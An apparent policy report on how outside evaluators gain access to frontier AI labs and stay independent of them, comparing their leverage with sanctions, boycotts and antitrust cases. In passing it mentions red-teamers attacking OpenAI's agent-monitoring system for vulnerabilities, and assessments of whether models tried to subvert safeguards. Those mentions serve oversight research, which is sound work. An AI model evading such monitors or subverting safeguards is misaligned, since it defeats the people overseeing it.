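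Anthropic's right to redact was also broader than the one it had described three weeks earlier. In October the company said it could require redactions only in narrow, predefined categories, but for the November assessment it could redact any non-public information. The two sets of terms may apply to different projects, since METR has often worked under several at once. Still, an outsider who had read only the October announcement would have expected to see more of the evidence.

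More access does not necessarily produce a more informative public report. An evaluator who sees training methods and research plans learns much more that a lab will want to keep secret than one who sees only a finished model. The March review of Anthropic's sabotage report had five redactions, none of them very important to METR's conclusions. In the autumn, METR had much deeper access and reached a more important conclusion, but it could publish less of the evidence.

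### Whether the access is too narrow

Critics of the OpenAI pilots mostly compare them with what Altman promised. Von Arx asked NPR's readers to imagine an "employee" who could discuss company information only with approved colleagues and had no Slack. Mowshowitz praised the choice of assessors and the questions they would study, but shared von Arx's complaint. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable. Their view deserves some weight because they know which systems an employee would use to investigate a problem.

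Transluce acknowledged in its announcement that its access was "not comparable" to an employee's. Apollo said the terms fell short of its standards for a credible embedded evaluation.

By early December Apollo was also complaining about the scope. Its head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had treated the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*. Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo unable to reach a definitive result. For example, one of Apollo's four claims is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use. To show this, Apollo would need records of internal use, which one part of one training run does not contain.

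Lama Ahmad, who leads OpenAI's work on outside assurance, described the assessors' access as deep and said it covered some of the most sensitive tools and models that the company's researchers use. An OpenAI spokesperson told NPR that no standards yet existed for embedded evaluations, and that the company expected to deepen its relationships with assessors over time and help establish good practice. The claim about standards is only partly right, because the Forum had published its conditions two months earlier and AEF-1 already existed, though neither is an established industry-wide standard.

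Security is a better argument for OpenAI's terms. Every outsider with a login gives thieves another way in, and evaluators are small organisations. METR disclosed two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key for using public models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its public infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information. After such incidents, a lab might well want to start by giving evaluators access to only a few models, on company devices. Security can justify that caution and some limits on files, but it is a weaker reason for controlling conversations on company premises. Anthropic agreed to much broader terms despite facing the same threat.

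Narrow access can also be productive. In October, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring its agents and had found several new vulnerabilities. Testing whether an agent can evade a particular monitor may require only the monitor and some time, but supporting a broad claim, such as that OpenAI's models have never tried to subvert its safeguards, requires far more. Apollo's pilot seems to combine a broad claim with access suited to more precise questions.

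Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, argued that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*. Even with full access, six people can examine only a small part of what a company with thousands of employees does.

### Whether the evaluators are independent

Bak-Coleman criticized AEF-1 on the grounds that rules about payment cannot remove an evaluator's hope of being invited back, and the same criticism applies to these agreements. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the six-week pilot with a more complete assessment in early 2027, using broader and deeper access, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report about OpenAI while waiting for OpenAI to decide how much access to give it next time. METR's first assessment at OpenAI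 is also one phase of a longer plan.

A lab could reduce this pressure by fixing the terms of the second assessment before the evaluator starts the first. OpenAI would then be unable to offer better terms in response to a favourable report. It would also be unable to use the pilot's results to adjust the programme, which is the usual reason for running a pilot.

The evaluators defend themselves mostly by pointing to rules and disclosure. METR and Transluce take no payment for the work. Apollo Research excludes anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluations of that company, and says it does not accept work that would misrepresent its research. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold equity in the company they examine or depend on it. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods among the company's rules for the pilots.

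These rules deal with money better than with ambition, as Bak-Coleman would predict. The evaluators' record is more reassuring. Although both had reason to be agreeable, METR's October review found Anthropic's report far from adequate just as METR was starting work inside the company, and Apollo publicly criticised OpenAI within weeks of starting its pilot. Two cases can't show how often evaluators quietly soften their criticism, but they count against the claim that evaluators keep silent in exchange for access.

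Commercial ties are a simpler problem. Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked much like contract work, since it will mainly help OpenAI's researchers improve their models. He also cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and that Goodfire had declined because it thought it could be more useful if it wasn't acquired. Refusing that much money is evidence of independence, but Goodfire's owners also know that OpenAI might return with a better offer. Goodfire can still do useful safety work at OpenAI, but "engineering partner" would describe its role to the public more accurately than "assessor".

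Accenture, which Anthropic lists among its evaluators, seems to fail the Forum's first condition more clearly, because it does significant business with Anthropic. It announced a partnership with the lab in December 2025 and sells services built on Claude. It may still be competent to check a company's procedures.

In January 2026 Apollo Research announced that it was becoming a public benefit corporation, which allows it to raise money from investors. It now offers a monitoring product called Watcher, and AI labs are obvious potential customers. If a lab became a large Watcher customer while Apollo was assessing it, Apollo would have the kind of tie that the letter rules out.

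Evaluators don't need permission to test a model when the company that made it publishes its weights, the numbers that let anyone run it. METR evaluated DeepSeek and Qwen models in 2025 without any involvement from the Chinese companies that made them, so it didn't have to negotiate redactions or stay on good terms with them. But this works only for published models, and it doesn't show how a company trains them or uses them internally.

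### Whether anyone refused

None of OpenAI's four assessors turned down the company's terms. Apollo signed an agreement it considered below its own standard, and when OpenAI narrowed the work, Apollo complained but continued. It still plans to publish its reports. The Forum's letter had not committed anyone to refuse, and no evaluator on the list publicly made employee-like access a condition of taking part. An evaluator may have privately refused between September and November, but a private refusal puts little pressure on the next lab.

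Accepting the terms was reasonable for each evaluator individually. Apollo will learn things about OpenAI's training that it could not learn from outside. If it left, it would give up that knowledge, while three other assessors would continue and OpenAI could still say that outsiders were examining its models. In the model's terms, V was small for each evaluator because there were four of them.

The four assessors had more bargaining power together than separately. OpenAI's chief executive had made a public promise, a competitor had already agreed to something close to it, and few other groups had the skill to do the work. The medical editors who refused unregistered trials acted jointly, so a drug company could not simply submit to another of their journals. If the four assessors had all asked for the right to speak to any employee, OpenAI would have had to grant it, recruit less respected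 evaluators or explain why it had none. The assessors probably negotiated separately, since their agreements differ so much in length, scope and publication rights.

METR was in the best position to refuse OpenAI's narrower terms, because it was already working under Anthropic's broader ones when OpenAI announced its own. It instead agreed to study one training run, and may have judged that OpenAI's largest run was worth seeing on almost any terms. That decision is defensible, especially if the run contains misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests missed. It also means that a lab can offer narrower access than its competitor and still get the same respected evaluator.

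### What the law requires

Neither the European nor the American rules give evaluators an employee's access.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to a duty to use outside evaluators. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed, while Meta declined. For the most serious risks, signatories must let qualified independent evaluators test a model, in addition to testing it themselves. This requirement has two main exceptions. A company can skip the outside test if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through the process. It can also do so if it searched early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and found none, but it then has to allow for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk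 is acceptable.

The second exception gives evaluators limited leverage. If every qualified group refused a lab's terms, the lab could not simply claim that it had not looked, but it could plausibly argue that its search had failed and release the model anyway. The code requires adequate access for the tests, but not access to Slack or to any employee an evaluator wants to meet.

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large frontier developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks, and to say how much outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. A developer that used none can comply by saying so. The Illinois act goes further by requiring audits, but these check whether a company followed its own rules, not whether its models are dangerous, so a company with a weak safety policy could pass easily. The White House Accord is a pledge,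 and a company can satisfy it with an arrangement much narrower than the one METR has at Anthropic.

The Forum's signatories want lawmakers and standards bodies to write conditions like theirs into binding rules. The Illinois duty begins on 1 January 2028, a little over a year after the OpenAI pilots started. If auditors and regulators look for an existing model of outside access before then, they will find Anthropic's agreement with METR and OpenAI's much narrower agreements, and the labs have an obvious reason to prefer the narrower kind.

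## What the cases share, where they differ and what larger samples show

In eight of the fifteen demands below, outsiders got most of what they asked for. The ratings of cost and substitutes are rough judgements, and "not needed" means the target could do without whatever the outsiders might withhold.

| Case | Ask | Cost to target | What outsiders could withhold | Substitutes | Easy to check? | Carried out? | Result |
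|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet exit tax, 1972–73 | drop the tax | low | normal tariffs, credit | some | yes | no | tax dropped |
| Soviet emigration, 1974–75 | 60,000 visas a year | high | normal tariffs, credit | some | yes | yes | refused |
| North Korea, 1994–2002 | freeze plutonium production | medium | oil, new reactors | few | yes | yes, in 2002 | freeze held for eight years |
| Sullivan's code, 1977–86 | reform workplaces | low | investment | few | partly | yes, by some investors | 181 signatories by 1985 |
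| Sullivan's call to leave, 1987 | quit South Africa | high | his endorsement | not needed | yes | yes | signatories' council refused |
| Trial registration, 2005 | register before enrolment | low | publication | few | yes | yes, against offenders | registrations up 73 per cent |
| Trial data, 2016–17 | share patient records | medium | publication | few | partly | no | statement of plans only |
| Facebook data, 2019 | deliver promised data | high | research grants | not needed | partly | yes | weak dataset, full one later |
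| Grant to OpenAI, 2017 | board seat | low | $30 million | some | yes | no | seat granted |
| OpenAI staff, 2023 | reinstate Altman, replace board | high | their labour | none | yes | no | won in days |
| Attorneys general, 2025 | keep non-profit control | medium | legal clearance | none | yes | no | agreed |
| KAIST, 2018 | renounce autonomous weapons | low | academic cooperation | few | no | briefly | pledge within days |
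| Safe harbour, 2024 | protect uninvited testers | low | very little | not needed | yes | no | partial protection |
| METR's reviews, 2025–26 | publish without a veto | low | reviews | few | yes | no | won on some projects |
| Evaluators in OpenAI, 2026 | employee-like access | medium | assessments | some | yes | no | narrower access |

### Which features go with success

Sorting the demands by cost and substitutes gives these success rates, with partial results counted as failures:

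| | Low cost to target | Medium or high cost |
|---|---|---|
| Few or no substitutes | 3 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| Some substitutes, or not needed | 2 of 3 | 0 of 4 |

Outsiders usually won when they asked the target to give up little or when it could not replace them. They never won when they asked for a lot and the target could replace them. The three large demands that succeeded came from nearly all of a company's staff, from two officials whose clearance the target needed, and from a superpower offering oil and reactors. These results fit the bargaining model, but the fit looks better than it is because anyone rating the cases already knows how they ended.

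In both failures in the top row, the outsiders could have withheld something valuable and chose not to. Researchers could not easily replace the leading medical journals, but the editors doubted that universal data sharing was feasible and softened their demand. METR had few rivals, but it never said it would refuse a review that came with a veto.

Whether outsiders could check compliance had little to do with whether the target agreed. The Soviet government refused even though its visas were easy to count, while KAIST gave its pledge within days, perhaps partly because the pledge was nearly impossible to check. Checking matters more once an agreement is made, because it determines how much the agreement is worth.

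Congress, the American government in 2002, Sullivan in 1987 and Facebook's funders all withheld something from the whole target, and none of them clearly got what they wanted as a result. The journals and Sullivan's investors did better because they punished individual offenders while most of the others complied. In the other six successes, the target agreed before the outsiders had withheld much.

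Fifteen demands from twelve disputes are far too few to separate one cause from another. OpenAI was a target in six of the twelve, so its particular circumstances strongly affect the results, and most of the outsiders were American. The disputes are also well known and well documented, whereas a random sample would include many unremarkable requests that a company granted or ignored without anyone writing about them. The number of successes also depends on judgement. It falls from eight to six if the Korean freeze is counted as a failure because North Korea later built a bomb, and KAIST's pledge is counted as one because it may have changed nothing.

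No outside evaluator in these cases demanded that a lab delay or withdraw a model, so the cases also lack the evidence that would be most useful.

### How often economic sanctions work

Researchers have counted hundreds of attempts by governments to change each other's behaviour through economic pressure. The best-known count is by the economist Gary Hufbauer, in *Sanctions Sometimes Succeed*, and his co-authors, who judged that sanctions worked in about a third of 224 episodes between 1914 and 2014. They counted an episode as a success if the government imposing sanctions achieved at least part of its goal and the sanctions contributed substantially. Adding up their figures for the whole century gives these rates:

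| Goal | Successes | Episodes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 23 | 46 | 50% |
| Regime change or democracy | 29 | 90 | 32% |
| Weakening a military | 10 | 32 | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 10 | 36 | 28% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 4 | 20 | 20% |
| All | 76 | 224 | 34% |

Modest demands succeeded most often, as in the smaller set of cases. Sanctions also worked more often between countries already on cordial terms (46 per cent of episodes) than between antagonists (18 per cent). Hufbauer attributes this to friends having more to lose. This supports Baldwin's idea that rewarding someone now makes it possible to threaten them later, although the difference may also arise because friends quarrel over smaller things.

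Other scholars think Hufbauer and his co-authors were far too generous. The political scientist Robert Pape accepted only five of the 115 cases in their 1990 edition as successes, or 4.3 per cent, according to the course notes *Sanctions Effectiveness*. He attributed many of the other claimed successes to military force, or found that the target had never made the concession. Both sides studied largely the same events, so their counts differ because of how much credit each gave to sanctions when several things happened at once. Credit is similarly hard to assign in the cases of Facebook's dataset and the Soviet exit tax.

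Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014), in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005*, assembled a larger collection that includes threats. It has 1,412 cases. Governments imposed sanctions in 845 of them and only threatened to in the other 567. The success rate depends on the definition and on what one does with the 388 cases that were still going on or whose outcome nobody could establish:

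| What counts as success | Successes | Share of all 1,412 | Share of the 1,024 with known outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target gave in, fully or partly | 384 | 27% | 38% |
| Target gave in or negotiated a settlement | 576 | 41% | 56% |
| Researchers judged that the sender did better than the target | 454 | 32% | 44% |

Nearly half of these cases were purely trade disputes, such as quarrels over import rules, where the stakes are usually lower than in a war, so the rates are not directly comparable with Hufbauer's. Published success rates for conditional pressure range from 4 to 56 per cent, so any single figure is much less useful to a funder than the patterns within each dataset.

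### Threats that leave little trace

Under the middle definition, 262 of the 576 successes came before the government had imposed any sanctions. If unknown outcomes count as failures, the success rate was 46 per cent in cases that never went beyond a threat and 37 per cent in cases where the government imposed sanctions.

Part of the difference comes from which cases reach the second stage. Suppose a government threatens 100 countries with sanctions. Forty can see that they would give in once sanctions began, so they give in straight away. The other 60 hold out, and the government imposes sanctions on them. Ten of these find the sanctions worse than they expected and give in. Someone who studies only imposed sanctions will find 10 successes in 60, or 17 per cent, although the threats and sanctions together worked in half the cases.

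This is a selection effect: the way cases enter a sample distorts the result. The problem was severe in early studies of sanctions. *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024) explains that scholars once concluded that sanctions never work because they studied famous cases such as the American embargo on Cuba, which was famous because it had gone on for so long without working. Early successes are quickly forgotten. Some targets also behave well because they expect sanctions, before anyone threatens them, and no dataset includes those cases.

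The same reasoning applies to the ControlAI adviser's complaint that no outside evaluation is known to have stopped or delayed a release. If a lab fixed a model early because it expected METR to criticise it, outsiders would probably never hear of it. The lack of known cases is therefore weaker evidence that evaluations fail than it seems. But labs can also ignore evaluators without anyone noticing, so it would be wrong to assume that many such early fixes happen.

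Selection can also make threats look more effective than they are. Governments choose whom to threaten, and presumably prefer disputes they expect to win. They also make threats in private and drop them when the target doesn't respond. Morgan and colleagues found their cases through newspapers and news archives, which probably miss such threats. So a success rate of 46 per cent for threats doesn't mean that a government, or an evaluator, would succeed nearly half the time if it started making more threats.

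According to Felbermayr and colleagues, threats work better when the demand is precise and unambiguous, and when the target expects to lose a lot relative to what it would give up by complying. Nixon's linkage and Open Philanthropy's plan to review its grant were both vague, which counts against them. Sanctions work less well when both sides expect more conflicts in future, probably because a target that gives in once may invite the next demand. This could be a serious obstacle for labs and evaluators, who expect to deal with each other for years.

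They also argue that a failed sanction can be worth imposing because it makes later threats believable. By this reasoning, Congress lost the Soviet trade deal but showed other governments that it would carry out such a threat. AI evaluators have no comparable record, since none appears to have publicly turned down a lab's terms.

### Boycotts of companies

A frontier lab is a company, so consumer boycotts may be a closer comparison than sanctions on a state. King's *The Tactical Disruptiveness of Social Movements* (2011) studied 133 boycotts of publicly traded companies in the United States between 1990 and 2005, with 189 targets, including some foreign firms such as Toyota. It cites estimates that at least a quarter of prominent boycotts win some concession. In King's earlier study from 2008, 53 of 144 boycotted firms (37 per cent) conceded, according to NewsOne's *Some Boycotts Are Effective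 But Not For the Reason You Think*. Kellogg Insight's *How Do Activists Create Change?* (2015) reports that the company gave in to about 22 per cent of 210 boycotts in a later study by King and two colleagues. The studies used different samples, and the 37 per cent is a share of firms, while the 22 per cent is a share of boycotts.

These rates cover only boycotts big enough to get into the news. King took his sample from five national newspapers and acknowledges that it leaves out boycotts that none of them covered, most of which probably achieved nothing. It would also leave out companies that gave in to a private boycott threat. The two omissions push the rate in opposite directions, and nobody knows which effect is larger.

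King's main finding, in the 2008 study, is that media attention predicted whether a boycotted company would concede, especially if its reputation had recently declined. An earlier fall in sales did not predict this, and consumers rarely change what they buy for long. Share prices fell by an average of half a per cent when activists announced a boycott and by 0.7 per cent for each day of national coverage, according to the Kellogg School's *Boycotts and the bottom line* (2011). By contrast, Teoh and colleagues found that the South African divestment campaign had almost no effect on share prices. One possible reason is that a boycott reveals something new about a company, whereas investors already knew which firms operated in South Africa.

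Boycotts of companies near the top of *Fortune*'s reputation ranking got 4.4 times as much coverage as boycotts of unranked companies. King concludes that admired companies do better to concede early. A lab that presents itself as the responsible one may therefore be easier to embarrass than a lab that has never claimed to be. That would fit what happened with the AI Safety Index survey, which Anthropic began answering and xAI stopped answering.

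Companies can also answer bad publicity with good publicity. In 1990 a Christian group boycotted Burger King for sponsoring television programmes it considered indecent. After two months, the company took out newspaper advertisements supporting "traditional American values on television". Toyota conceded more in 2001, when Jesse Jackson's Rainbow Coalition objected to an advertisement it considered racist. The company withdrew the advertisement and announced a 35 per cent increase in its spending with minority businesses. Withdrawing one advertisement costs a car company very little, so even this success fits the pattern of companies granting cheap requests.

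King and his colleagues think small concessions can grow. They followed 300 large American companies from 1993 to 2009 and found that those activists targeted most were the most likely to set up a social responsibility committee or publish a regular report. The share of companies with such a committee rose from about 13 to 28 per cent. The reforms usually lasted, and the companies had to hire people who cared about the subject, sometimes former activists. Sullivan's code also grew stricter. But small concessions can also shrink when competition increases, as they did when Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta weakened or dropped promises to pause.

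King has become less confident about boycotts since then. He told the Northwestern Institute for Policy Research that activists now announce so many boycotts that a company might do better to "wait it out". If evaluators and campaigners made many public complaints about labs, each complaint might similarly get less attention.

### Animal welfare campaigns

Animal welfare groups have won some of the largest concessions from companies, also mainly by threatening their reputations. The Earth Island Institute organised a boycott of Heinz's StarKist tuna because the nets that caught it also killed dolphins. The boycott was meant to link a company known for wholesome food with the slaughter of dolphins, and the institute's director did not expect it to hurt sales. In 1990 Heinz promised to stop buying tuna caught in ways that harmed dolphins, and its main American competitors quickly followed.

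Campaigns for cage-free eggs offer some evidence on whether companies keep such promises. Over the past two decades, campaigners have persuaded many hundreds of food companies to pledge to stop buying eggs from caged hens. The Open Wing Alliance, a coalition of the groups that run these campaigns, has reported that companies fulfilled about nine in ten of the pledges due by the early 2020s. The figure is encouraging, but it comes from the campaigners and relies heavily on companies' own reports. It also gives a small restaurant chain the same weight as a supermarket. In the United States, where several of the largest grocers fell behind, only about 40 per cent of laying hens were cage-free by 2024. And because the count includes only companies that had already made a pledge, it doesn't show how often companies agree to campaigners' demands.

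These groups could campaign against one similar company after another with the same demand, and each pledge made the next company look worse for refusing. AI evaluators have few chances to repeat a demand this way because there are only a handful of frontier labs. The first lab to accept a term can still put pressure on the others, as Anthropic's agreement with METR did on OpenAI.

### Why joint action is difficult

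A target can often escape pressure by finding other trading partners. After Western countries restricted imports of Russian oil in 2022, China and India's share of Russia's crude exports rose from 26 per cent in 2021 to about 75 per cent in early 2023, according to research that Felbermayr and colleagues cite. The United States has sometimes responded by punishing the substitute, as when the French bank BNP Paribas paid $8.9 billion for processing payments for countries under American sanctions. An AI evaluator cannot punish a rival evaluator that accepts weaker terms.

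Groups of countries seem to succeed with sanctions more often than single countries. In Morgan and colleagues' data, targets gave in to 170 of 335 joint efforts whose outcome is known (51 per cent) and to 214 of 689 efforts by one country (31 per cent). Hufbauer is more doubtful about coalitions, because their members often have to weaken the sanctions to agree on them. They can both be right, because countries may find it easiest to unite when the target has few friends and the demand is widely accepted, so some joint efforts would have succeeded anyway. The medical editors' experience fits both views, since by acting together they won on registration but also weakened their data-sharing rule.

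Evaluators who want to act together are also tempted to defect. Suppose four evaluators all refuse a lab's terms. The lab now badly needs one credible evaluator, so the first to give in can expect good access and a lot of influence. If each suspects that another will give in, each has a reason to go first, even though they would all get better terms by holding out together. They could reduce this suspicion by promising one another to refuse, but that promise might be illegal in the United States.

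### When an agreed refusal breaks antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements "in restraint of trade". Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, explains that courts treat some agreements, such as price fixing, as illegal in themselves, whatever their benefits. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing benefits to competition against harms. Felstead, who is writing about agreements between labs, warns that even a joint promise to pause development when a model proves dangerous could look like an illegal restriction on output. Agreements between evaluators raise the different question of when competing suppliers may jointly refuse to serve a customer.

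Two Supreme Court decisions show the range of possible answers. *NAACP v. Claiborne Hardware* (1982) concerned a boycott that black residents of Claiborne County, Mississippi, began in 1966. They stopped buying from white merchants to press demands that included desegregated schools and the hiring of black police officers. The merchants sued, and Mississippi's courts held the boycotters liable for more than $1 million. The Supreme Court reversed the judgment, ruling that the First Amendment protected the non-violent parts of a boycott aimed at political and economic equality.

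The Supreme Court reached the opposite result in *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About 100 private lawyers in Washington, D.C., who regularly represented poor defendants, agreed in 1983 to take no new cases until the city raised their fees. The city gave in within about two weeks. The lawyers argued that they were making a political protest and that better pay would give defendants a better defence. The Court held that, even though the customer was a government and the cause might be good, the boycott was illegal price fixing because its immediate purpose was to increase the participants' pay.

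Evaluators fall somewhere between the lawyers and the Mississippi boycotters. METR and Transluce take no payment from OpenAI for their assessments, so a joint demand for publication rights would not raise their fees. Their purpose is to inform the public, which makes them look more like the boycotters. But like the lawyers, they would be acting as suppliers of a service, and better access could help them attract funding and staff. Apollo Research and Goodfire are businesses, and a joint refusal that included them would look more commercial.

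Good intentions would not be enough to defend a joint refusal by evaluators under antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected the argument that engineers could ban competitive bidding because low prices would lead to unsafe buildings. In *FTC v. Indiana Federation of Dentists* (1986), it ruled against an agreement among dentists not to send X-rays to insurers, although the dentists said they were protecting patients. The second case is uncomfortably close to one in which evaluators jointly withhold a service and say their terms protect the public. One difference is that the dentists were keeping information from their customers, while the evaluators would be trying to publish more information.

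Being a non-profit is not a complete defence either. The Sherman Act can cover a non-profit's commercial activities, though courts have not settled whether an unpaid safety assessment counts as one. The Federal Trade Commission has limited power over genuine charities, but the Justice Department or a lab could still sue. The type of demand could also matter, because a joint call for labs to delay dangerous models looks more like political protest than a joint demand for better working conditions does. If courts agreed, the demands that labs are least likely to accept could have the strongest legal protection. But *Claiborne Hardware* was about citizens seeking equal rights, partly from their own government, and it is unclear how far it would protect professionals who jointly refuse to serve a private company.

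There is little official guidance, and the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. Felstead suggests that labs ask the Justice Department for a "business review", in which it comments on a specific plan in advance, and evaluators could presumably do the same. Felstead (2025) points out in his longer paper, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, that the possibility of legal action can deter cooperation even when the fear is unfounded. The deterrent is probably stronger for a small non-profit than for a lab, since defending one lawsuit could use up much of the non-profit's budget.

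Evaluators take less legal risk if each decides separately which terms it will accept and publishes them. Antitrust law generally allows a supplier to choose its own customers, and several suppliers may reach the same decision independently. A shared standard such as AEF-1 is also easier to defend if evaluators use it to describe their working conditions and remain free to accept weaker terms, but this also allows a lab to find an evaluator that will accept them.
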